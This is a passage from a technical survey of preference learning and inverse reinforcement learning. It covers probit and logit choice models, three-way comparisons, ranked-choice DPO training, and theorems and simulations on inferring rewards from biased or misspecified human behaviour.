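Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give an efficient method that estimates every entry of μ and Σ to within ε from about n²/ε² full rankings of three options, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term for rare rankings. Halving the error or doubling the number of options takes about four times as much data. No method can do much better, because every pair of options must appear together in about 1/ε² questions. Because of the term for rare rankings, the guaranteed sample size grows by a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million, if the least common ranking becomes half as common. This guarantee covers the worst case, and far less data may be enough in practice. For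 language models, a network would also have to predict the covariances from the text, since responses rarely recur in the data.

### Synthetic data, sushi and films

To test each model, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues took six items that one person had rated or ranked. The model received the person's ranking of four items and predicted which of the other two the person preferred. The logit model cannot use this ranking because it gives everyone the same average utilities. The table shows median accuracy in percent for some of the datasets.

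| Data | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, equal means, random correlations | 50 | 51 | 67 |
| Synthetic, unequal means, random correlations | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Synthetic, unequal means, independent noise | 70 | 66 | 70 |
| Sushi, every person ranked every item | 66 | 65 | 68 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| MovieLens films with over 50,000 ratings | 59 | 55 | 59 |
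| Netflix films with over 150,000 ratings | 61 | 56 | 61 |

The synthetic results match the theory. Training on pairs did no better than guessing when the means were equal, but it gave a partial gain when they were unequal, because pairs then constrain the covariances without determining them.

On real data, the best-of-three probit lost almost all of its advantage over the logit model. Across 16 combinations of dataset and input features, it matched the logit's median accuracy in 14, beat it by two points on the sushi rankings, and fell one point short on one set of films. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call the improvement modest and point to strong mean effects, meaning that some items are more popular than others. The probit trained on pairs did worse than the logit in all 16 combinations, by one to five points, as would be expected if pairwise data leave the probit's extra parameters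 free to fit noise.

The learned correlations were nevertheless plausible. On the Netflix data, *Spider-Man* and its sequel had a correlation of 0.56, and *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* had one of −0.41. The correlations were most useful for choosing sets of items. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used each model to design sushi menus. With one item, every model's menu was fatty tuna. With two, the logit model's menu added ordinary tuna, which appeals to much the same people. The best-of-three probit's menu had ordinary tuna and sea urchin, a divisive item whose utility correlates negatively with that of both kinds of tuna. More people in the test data had their favourite on this menu than on the logit model's. A system that gives everyone a single response needs only the mean utilities, so correlations matter mainly when a system offers several responses or adapts to a particular person.

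### Opposed groups of people

Correlations often arise because people want different things. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) models each person's reward as a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights that vary from person to person. If half the people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite, every pair splits 50/50. With one anonymous comparison per person, this population looks the same as one in which everyone is indifferent between the responses.

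Choices among three responses can distinguish divided preferences from indifference when pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose one response is formal, one is casual and one is in between, and each step up in formality adds 3 points of utility for half the people and subtracts 3 for the other half. Under the logit rule with β = 1, the middle response wins half its comparisons against either extreme, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But people choose it from all three only 5% of the time, compared with 33% if they were indifferent.

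Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics showing that one choice among three options from each of infinitely many people identifies the whole distribution of weights. The theorem requires that the features vary enough and that the options shown do not depend on the person's tastes. Many varied pairs from the same person would also reveal that person's weights, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of weights, so this method is impractical for a realistic reward model.

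Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user make one choice. An algorithm inferred the groups from these choices and trained a DPO model for each. With three-way choices, accuracy was 58% for both opposed personalities, compared with 52% and 55% with pairs. For the third personality, three-way choices did slightly worse than pairs, at 63% compared with 65%. Although three-way choices make the users' preferences identifiable in principle, these models still fell well short of models trained on a large dataset with the true groups, which reached 71% to 77%.

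Fitting one logit reward to such a mixed population can also make the ranking of two responses depend on a third, even though the logit rule obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example. Half the users value response X at 6 and response Y at 1, and the other half value X at 3 and Y at 9. Y has the higher average value and narrowly wins the comparison, so DPO ranks it first. When a response Z that everyone values at 2 is added, X beats Z 86% of the time, Y beats Z only 63% of the time, and DPO ranks X first. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) explains that Bradley-Terry training finds the logit model closest to the observed preference probabilities, so including other pairs can change which model is closest.

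### What each kind of question reveals

A parameter may be identifiable from one kind of question but not from another. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyzes this problem for disagreement between annotators. If anonymous annotators split 50/50 on a pair, each may be wavering, they may belong to two firmly opposed camps, or they may have no preference and be guessing because the form forced them to choose. Anonymous forced choices identify only the average preference, so they fit all three explanations equally well.

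Asking the same person the same question twice separates stable disagreement between people from wavering by individuals. If two different people disagree 50% of the time but the same person contradicts an earlier answer only 10% of the time, most of the disagreement is stable. This inference assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their tastes, so annotators who remember their first answer would make opinions look more stable than they are. An option to abstain identifies the share of people with no strict preference. Identifying this share along with stable disagreement and wavering requires both repeated questions and an option to abstain.

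Other choice models show the same pattern. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) recovers its model's parameters from menus of two and three options, using how a third option changes the relative probability of the first two, so violations of IIA become useful data. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that binary choices alone cannot uniquely determine how difficult each comparison is, but cites a condition under which they can rank the difficulties. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, A over C 80% and B over C 60%. B is better than C, so A's lead over B is smaller than its lead over C. Since A still wins more often against B, comparing A with B must be easier.

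### Ranked-choice training of language models

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) trained language models directly on choices from sets of more than two responses. For each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset, they generated five responses and ranked them with an existing reward model. The pairwise methods used the best and worst of the five. The other methods used either the best response or the top two in order, and treated the rest as losers.

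They combined this feedback with two choice models: the multinomial logit, which extends the logit rule to sets of more than two responses, and a Mallows model, which depends only on the order of the responses. Under the Mallows model, the better response in a pair wins with the same probability however much better it is. The table shows win rates in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct against fixed reference answers on two benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge except in the last column.

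| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Multinomial logit, single best | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows, single best | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

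Richer feedback scored higher on AlpacaEval before adjusting for answer length, but the advantage nearly disappeared after the adjustment. There was no advantage on Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini as the judge, where the Mallows model trained on pairs scored highest. Changing the choice model had a larger effect than changing the feedback. Moving from DPO to the Mallows model on the same pairs raised the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 points, and moving from pairs to the top two added another 4.3.

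These runs do not test the correlated probit, because neither choice model includes correlations between responses. A single reward model produced every ranking, so the data could not have contained opposed tastes either. The study does suggest that breaking rankings into pairs is a poor way to use them. Training DPO on all the pairs implied by the top-two rankings took 11.5 hours and gave a 38.5% win rate on AlpacaEval. Training directly on the same rankings took 3.5 hours, and ordinary DPO took 1.5 hours.

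None of these experiments measured how much more work a three-way question is for an annotator. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reused existing ratings, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated their users, and Tang and Feng measured only computing time. Reading three responses instead of two could take about 50% longer when the answers are long. Tang and Feng also found that ranking the top three or four of five responses generally did no better than ranking the top two, and suggest that the lower places are harder to judge reliably. Not every question has to involve extra work, however. Saravanan and colleagues propose keeping anonymous pairs as the main source of data and repeating questions only on a smaller calibration set.

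## Theorems on inferring reward from imperfect behaviour

People's actions, like the comparisons they make, are evidence of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover a reward function from behaviour such as driving or playing a game. Like preference optimization, it needs a model of how rewards lead to choices. In IRL, that model must also account for people planning badly or misjudging the odds, which can happen when they act over many steps, so that a program can separate these mistakes from what people want.

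### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's reward function from their planner. The planner contains all of the person's skills and biases, and it turns the reward into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation would add nothing, and ask which pairs of planner and reward could have produced it.

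Take a person who can choose action A or action B and always chooses A. Leaving ties aside, there are two possible rewards and four possible planners:

| Planner | Action if A is better | Action if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the better action | A | B |
| Takes the worse action | B | A |
| Always takes A | A | A |
| Always takes B | B | B |

Action A appears twice in each column, so seeing the person choose A does not favour either reward.

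Every planner p has a negated planner, −p, which acts on a reward R as p would act on −R. A person with planner −p and reward −R therefore behaves exactly like a person with planner p and reward R in every task, so watching the person in more situations does not help distinguish the two cases. The logit rule has the same symmetry. It predicts that people choose A 88% of the time both when A leads by 1 point and β = 2 and when A trails by 1 point and β = −2. Users of the rule avoid this ambiguity only by assuming that β is positive.

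This ambiguity matters because an AI system that maximizes one of two opposite reward functions minimizes the other. By contrast, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, points out that two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy. If the better of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the worse gives −1, always taking the same action risks a regret of 2. Flipping a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever action is better, and no policy can guarantee less.

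### Why simplicity does not help

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the hypothesis. Negating both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the true pair and the negated pair have similar complexity.

Some of the simplest pairs are also useless. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that reproduces the person's policy. Another gives 1 point to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, which implies that the person never makes a mistake. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than these, because applying that pair's planner to its reward yields the policy, and a short, fixed piece of code can turn the policy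 into a useless pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the realistic pair is probably longer, since it must specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In anchoring experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

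The proved part is also limited, because "similar complexity" means within a constant that depends on the programming language. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, a difference of 10 bits makes one pair about a thousand times more likely than the other. A simplicity rule could strongly favour R over −R in a particular language, but this would depend on arbitrary features of the language, such as whether it describes rewards or costs more briefly, rather than on the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

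Uncertainty about a person's beliefs can also make opposite rewards fit the same behaviour, without the perhaps far-fetched assumption of a planner that seeks the worst outcome. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, given his confidence, that he has the four tens. Her call is sensible under either explanation, though the two rewards are exact opposites.

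### Assumptions that break the tie

If Alice knows Bob's cards, and she calls when her hand is better and folds when it is worse, she presumably wants money. This inference assumes that people choose well when they have the relevant information. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation cannot establish them. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes.

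Preference optimization relies on the same kind of assumption when it treats the response that labellers usually choose as the better one. Any systematic mistake they make then becomes part of the inferred reward. If labellers tend to choose confident answers over correct ones, a reward model trained on their choices assigns higher reward to confidence, and more labels from the same people only strengthen the evidence for this mistaken reward. Under the weaker assumption that people are close to noisily rational, a program can start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach promising.

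Tasks with known rewards, such as the calibration questions that experimenters use to estimate β, can also help separate the planner from the reward. In the two-action example, if the observer knows that A is better in one task and the person chooses A, the observer can rule out the planner that takes the worse action. With enough such tasks, a program can learn the planner and then use it to infer rewards elsewhere. But such tasks are scarce, and even in a game with a clear score, the score may not be the player's reward, since a parent may lose to a child on purpose. The planner must also be the same in the new tasks, and it is not if labellers judge code more reliably than poems.

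### What the standard models can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows how far people can depart from a program's model of their behaviour before the inferred reward goes wrong. It covers the three most common models and assumes unlimited data. All three use the value of an action, which is the reward it brings now plus the discounted reward that follows.

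The optimality model assumes that people take only the actions with the highest value, calculated as if all their later choices will be perfect. The Boltzmann model applies the logit rule to the same values, so the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β · value). The causal-entropy model assumes that people maximize total reward plus a weight α times the entropy of their choices at each step. They therefore value a state more if it leaves several good options open.

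Skalse and Abate judge an inferred reward by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
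| Causal entropy | A wrong α, and some others with no simple description | A wrong α |

Optimal behaviour does not reveal the whole ranking, even when the optimality model is correct, because it contains no information about how suboptimal actions compare with each other. Errors in the Boltzmann model matter much less when only the best policy is needed. Similarly, any increasing link correctly identifies the better of two responses that people compare directly.

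The stronger standard is harder to meet, as a similar example with pairwise choices shows. Suppose A's reward is 2 points above C's and B's is 1.05 points above C's, and people compare each with C according to the probit model. Always giving B is slightly better than flipping a coin between A and C, which averages 1 point above C. A logit model fitted to these comparisons puts A 3.76 points above C and B 1.76 points above C. Under that model the coin flip averages 1.88 and looks better than B, even though the model still correctly ranks A first.

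None of the three models meets even the weaker standard if the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts, is wrong, or if the beliefs about how actions change the world are wrong. But both standards require exact agreement. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to nearly correct rewards, but left the question for later work.

### How small errors can become large ones

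A year later they showed that this presumption is wrong in the worst case. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in a reward function with a STARC metric, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. To compute it, they

- remove from each function everything that has no effect on how it ranks policies, such as a constant added to every reward,
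- rescale what is left to length 1, and
- take half the straight-line distance between the results.

A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The metric also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. In the example with A, B and C, the distance between the true and fitted rewards is only 0.03, so confusing probit with logit does little harm there.

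Small errors in predicted behaviour can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate proved that under any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, two reward functions can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce almost the same behaviour. The simplest case is near indifference. With β = 1, people choose A over B 50.25% of the time if A's reward is 0.01 higher and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower, so a difference of half a percentage point separates opposite preferences.

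Considering only large reward functions does not help, because adding 100 points for entering a state and subtracting a suitable amount for leaving it makes the function large but leaves the options in every decision as close in value as before.

A mistake of this kind does little harm to a person who really is nearly indifferent, because the metric measures regret relative to what is at stake. But we cannot tell from choices alone whether the stakes are small, because an erratic person with strong preferences would choose the same way.

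The result on discount rates is more troubling because it does not depend on near indifference. If a program assumes a discount rate that is wrong by any amount, it can infer a reward at least 0.5 away from the truth. This happens because a program can move reward between earlier and later steps without changing the predicted behaviour, but only for one particular discount rate.

Imagine a traveller who can go straight to a destination for 1 point or take a two-step detour that pays nothing at first and 2 points at the second step. The traveller multiplies rewards by 0.90 for each step of delay, so the detour is worth 1.8 and is the better choice. A program that assumes 0.91 can explain this equally well with two different rewards for the detour:

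| Inferred reward, first step | Inferred reward, second step | Value at 0.91 | Value at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| −91 | 101.98 | 1.80 | 0.78 |

If the program selects the second explanation, a system that uses it with the traveller's actual discount rate will wrongly take the direct route.

Wrong beliefs about the environment cause a similar problem. On a slippery grid, someone who tries to move right may go right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving exactly right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to move right earns an average of 1 point under both, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a grid without slipping, the same attempt would earn 1 point under the first function and −1 under the second.

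These two results require that actions influence what happens next. Unlike the result about near indifference, they do not apply when a labeller compares two complete responses, because that choice has no later steps to discount or predict.

### A case where better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a negative result. They represent the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure error in the model of behaviour as the KL divergence between people's actual action probabilities and the predicted ones.

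Their negative theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose inferred reward has an error of more than half the largest possible value. This person strongly favours tiny intervals around the exact actions in the dataset, such as an interval around 10.3 degrees if someone turned the wheel by that amount. The intervals are so narrow that the average difference from the model is negligible, but every action in the program's data comes from one of them. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the data exactly.

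The paper's positive theorem also assumes strong log-concavity, which means that as θ moves away from its best-fitting value, the logarithm of an action's probability curves downwards at least as fast as a parabola with curvature c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further. The theorem then bounds the expected reward error at 2/c times the error in the model of behaviour, averaged over the states that people visit.

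Suppose the data are unlimited, and let g(θ) be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to people's actions. Fitting selects the θ with the highest g, and the curvature condition implies that g at the true parameters is lower by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the fitted and true parameters. The average log-probability under people's real behaviour is at least as high as the highest g, and it exceeds g at the true parameters by exactly the KL divergence. So c/2 times the squared distance is at most that divergence. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues also impose it on people's behaviour.

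Suppose the only unknown is A's lead over B, and its true value is 1. The logit rule with β = 1 predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, but they actually choose it 80% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.013, and c is about 0.045 if leads stay below 3 points, so the theorem limits the error in the lead to about 0.76. The actual error is 0.39, because fitting the logit rule to the 80% rate gives a lead of 1.39.

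The guarantee weakens quickly outside such simple cases. As the lead grows, the logistic curve flattens and c approaches zero. The theorem does not cover modern reward models, which are neural networks, because the log-probability is generally not concave in the network's weights. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task that breaks the assumption, in which moving up is best for low and high values of the reward parameter but not for values in between.

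Further bounds cover people who discount too heavily or misunderstand the environment, but these can be extremely loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 points and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound allows a KL divergence of up to 500. The experiments are therefore better evidence than these bounds.

### Gridworlds, a moon lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues' first experiments placed simulated people on three grids of 8 by 4 squares. The goal was worth 3 points, a closer waypoint was worth 1 and ended the journey, and lava squares trapped them and gave no points. On 30% of moves they slipped, going in a different direction from the one they chose. The program inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4, assuming noisily optimal behaviour. In fact, each simulated person had one of two biases. Some underestimated how often they would slip and headed for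 the distant goal too readily, while others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, the reward error rose with the error in the model of behaviour, but less than proportionally.

The next experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 candidate values, and each dataset contained 10,000 observations. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their thrusters or had not finished learning the game. Again, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

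For the last experiment, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. Many failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. They then built models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The reward error fell as the share of the human policy increased.

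This is encouraging, but the improved models contained the policy they were meant to approximate. A researcher who replaces the logit rule with a psychological theory does not have that policy, and may correct one bias while getting another wrong. The experiment shows that the inferred reward improves when the model moves directly towards the true policy, but it did not test whether adopting prospect theory or a limited-foresight planner moves the model in that direction.

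### Why the two sets of theorems are compatible

Skalse and Abate criticize how Hong and colleagues measure reward error. If A's lead is its reward minus B's, leads of 0.01 and −0.01 are close in squared distance, although they imply opposite preferences. Leads of 1 and 100 are far apart, although both put A first. Reversing a preference between nearly equal options therefore counts as almost no error in Hong and colleagues' analysis, but as almost the largest possible error in Skalse and Abate's.

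The two analyses also differ in which reward functions they allow. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique set of parameters, and in each of their experiments only one number was unknown. Skalse and Abate's strongest results let the reward of every step vary freely. In the traveller example, a program told that the first step of the detour has zero reward would need to infer only the second reward. It would infer 1.98 instead of 2, an error of 1%, and could not arrive at the disastrous alternative of −91 and 101.98.

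Finally, Skalse and Abate study guarantees that must hold for every possible reward function, so a single bad case is enough for a model to fail. They acknowledge that restricting the reward functions, or favouring simple ones, may avoid some of their negative results. But the restricted set must still include the true reward, and a program cannot check that from behaviour alone.

Together, the theorems suggest that a better model of behaviour improves the inferred reward most reliably when prior knowledge leaves little else to infer. If the reward function is very flexible, a program can fit the behaviour perfectly even when a small error in its model of planning has led it to infer the wrong goals by a wide margin.

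### Watching someone who is still learning

These results all treat the person's policy as fixed, but people often learn what they like as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service user who tries several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. A predictor must estimate the rewards from the user's choices alone, without data on how much the user enjoyed each film.

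The first assumption is only that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss per step compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. Such a learner's choices reveal only the best action. If the learner always chooses A, the rewards of A and B could be 1 and 0, or both could be 0.5, since it has no regret in either case. Any predictor's average error will be at least 0.35 per step in one of these two cases, however long it observes the learner.

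Finding a good action, however, is easy. The predictor can assume that the learner's previous action was the best one and copy it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total regret is then at most 1 more than the learner's.

A learner who follows the logit rule reveals much more, because the frequency of each mistake depends on how bad it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner's estimates of the rewards converge to the true values and that the predictor knows β. The predictor counts how often the learner took each action and applies the logit rule in reverse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, once the learner has tried every action, the average error of this method shrinks towards zero as long as no action becomes vanishingly rare. The result extends to tasks with many states, with less weight on states that the learner seldom visits.

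More reliable learners can be harder to learn from. If A leads by 1 point, a learner with β = 1 picks B 27% of the time, but one with β = 5 picks it only 0.7% of the time. The part of the error bound that comes from limited data is about eight times as large for the second learner.

The requirement that the learner's estimates converge also excludes a common kind of mistake. Someone who watches one dull documentary and then avoids the genre may never learn that they would enjoy most others. The predictor would treat this false belief as a real dislike.

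## Simulations with boundedly rational planners

The theorems don't show how much ordinary human biases, such as impatience or short-sightedness, distort an inferred reward. Simulations can measure this because the researcher chooses each simulated person's reward and planner, and can compare the inferred reward with the true one.

### One update, many biases

To plan ahead, a person has to judge how good each situation is, counting what may follow from it. The standard way to compute this is the Bellman update:

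V(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s′ given s and a) · [r + γ · V(s′)]

The value V of situation s is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next situation s′, averaged over the situations that the best available action a may lead to. The discount rate γ makes later rewards count less. A planner starts with every value at zero and recalculates the values until they stop changing. If γ is 0.9 and the next move earns 10 points, the current situation has a value of 10, the one before it 9, and the one before that 8.1.

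Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, create biased planners by changing one part of this update at a time.

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | An average over actions, weighted by e^(β · value), replaces the maximum |
| Short horizon | The planner stops after h updates |
| Impatience | γ is lower |
| Hyperbolic discounting | [r + V(s′)] / [1 + k · V(s′)] replaces r + γ · V(s′) |
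| Optimism or pessimism | P becomes proportional to P · e^(ω · [r + γ · V(s′)]) |
| Illusion of control | P becomes proportional to Pⁿ |
| Distorted reward | A gain r becomes log(1 + r), and a loss of size x becomes −c · log(1 + x) |
| Attention to peaks | The larger of r and (1 − α) · r + α · V(s′) replaces r + γ · V(s′) |

With ω = 3.16, an optimist who faces an even chance of 1 point or nothing plans as if the chance of the point were 96%. Under the illusion of control, a planner with n = 3 treats an 80% chance that a move works as 98%. Values of n below 1 have the opposite effect, so n = 0.1 lowers the 80% to 53%. The distorted reward is based on prospect theory. With c = 2, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, and a gain of 100 counts less than twice as much as a gain of 10.

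### A preference that reverses

Many psychologists model impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt. With k = 1, a person choosing between 10 points after 1 step and 15 points after 3 steps values them at 10/2 = 5 and 15/4 = 3.75, and so prefers the sooner reward. Five steps earlier, the same rewards were 6 and 8 steps away and worth 10/7 ≈ 1.43 and 15/9 ≈ 1.67, so the person preferred the later one.

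Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because each extra step of delay multiplies both values by the same factor. A program that assumes exponential discounting will therefore infer the wrong preferences. Suppose the person follows the logit rule with β = 1, and so takes the sooner reward 78% of the time from close up and 44% from five steps further away. The program is given β, the sooner reward of 10, and equal numbers of choices from each distance, and it assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Its best estimate of the later reward is 11.3 instead of 15. It also predicts that the person mostly takes the sooner reward from either distance, so an assistant that relied on this estimate would never help the person hold out for the 15 points.

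Changing the discount rate does not correct the program's estimate of the later reward. A rate of 0.5 fits the choices better because it makes the distant choice almost a coin flip, but the best estimate is then 30.

The hyperbolic update in the table cannot produce the reversal either. For a single reward R that is d steps away, it gives a value of R / (1 + kdR), so 1/value equals 1/R + kd. Moving two rewards further away by the same number of steps adds the same amount to 1/value for each, so their order never changes. The simulations by Chan and colleagues therefore cover steep early discounting but not the reversals for which hyperbolic discounting is best known.

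*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of a plan that a person makes and then abandons. Buying a gym membership is worth −1 point, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. If rewards t steps away are multiplied by 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Only exponential discounting never leads to such changes of mind. A planner who counts everything within a fixed number of steps and nothing beyond it can also change their mind.

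Skalse and Abate prove that under non-exponential discounting, behaviour generally does not determine the reward well enough to identify the best policy, even with the right model of the person. Like their other results, this one allows the reward to be any function, whereas most of the simulations below restrict it to a small set of candidates.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

A person whose preferences reverse may or may not see it coming. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model both cases. Their agent values an action that is d steps in the future as

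value(a, d) = U(a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of the next action at delay d + 1

where U is the undiscounted reward, and it chooses by the logit rule. To compute the second term, the agent must predict its own next action. A naive agent predicts that action as if it would still discount from today's point of view. A sophisticated agent knows that by then the delay will be 0. In the example with 10 and 15 points, a naive agent sets out for the 15 points and gives in when the 10 points are close, while a sophisticated one looks for a route that avoids the temptation.

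Evans and colleagues placed these agents in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A program then gave equal prior weight to a range of rewards, discount parameters, noise levels and beliefs about which places were open, and calculated which combinations best explained an agent's path.

In one test, the agent ate doughnuts on two of three trips and took a long detour to the café on the other. The result from a program without time inconsistency was that the agent preferred doughnuts and the detour was noise. The full program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. That probability is close to even odds, and it rises if high noise is given a lower prior probability.

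These tests had no true reward to compare against, so Evans and colleagues used people's judgements as the standard. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is possible. In another experiment, people who had already seen the agent go to the café twice rated temptation highest as an explanation for a detour or a lapse. Without that history, both people and the program rated false beliefs or a simple preference as more plausible than time inconsistency. The agent's bias was therefore easiest to recognize when other evidence had already shown what it wanted.

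### When biased behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues asked how much a program can learn from a biased person if it knows the bias exactly.

Most of the tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Every action led to one of two states at random. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward, and each of these three rewards had four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The program received 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to update its probability for each candidate. It was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true candidate. Certainty in the true candidate gives a loss of 0, and equal probability on all 64 gives a loss of 4.16.

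With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except the distorted reward had at least one setting that led to better inference than perfectly rational behaviour. The best three were optimism with ω = 3.16, the illusion of control with n = 0.1, and noisy choice with β = 10. People with n = 0.1 think their actions matter less than they do, which is the reverse of an illusion of control. Many other settings, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse. Because the comparison picked the best setting of each bias after the fact, it shows that bias can help inference, but not that a typical biased person's preferences are easier to infer.

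A second environment shows why short-sighted planning can make a person's rewards easier to infer. It was a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice and holes, with a large reward far away and a smaller one nearby. A rational simulated person walked to the large reward whether the small one was worth 1 point or nothing, so the path did not reveal the small reward's value. A simulated person who planned only five steps ahead took the small reward if it was worth anything and ignored it otherwise.

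Noise can reveal rewards in the same way. If action A earns some positive amount and action B earns nothing, a rational person always picks A, whereas someone who follows the logit rule picks A more often the more it earns. Chan and colleagues prove that the logit chooser's policy here reveals the reward completely, while the rational person's reveals nothing about it. But the proof assumes that β is known. If it isn't, the choices determine only the product of β and the reward.

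The last environment was a driving simulator in which a car had to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the program was given that number. In one test, the program inferred which of four possible weights the driver placed on keeping to a target speed. Assigning equal probability to all four would give a log loss of 1.386. In another test, it estimated all the weights of the reward function with a standard approximate method.

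| Planning horizon | Log loss, four candidates | Similarity of estimated weights to the true ones | Return from the estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

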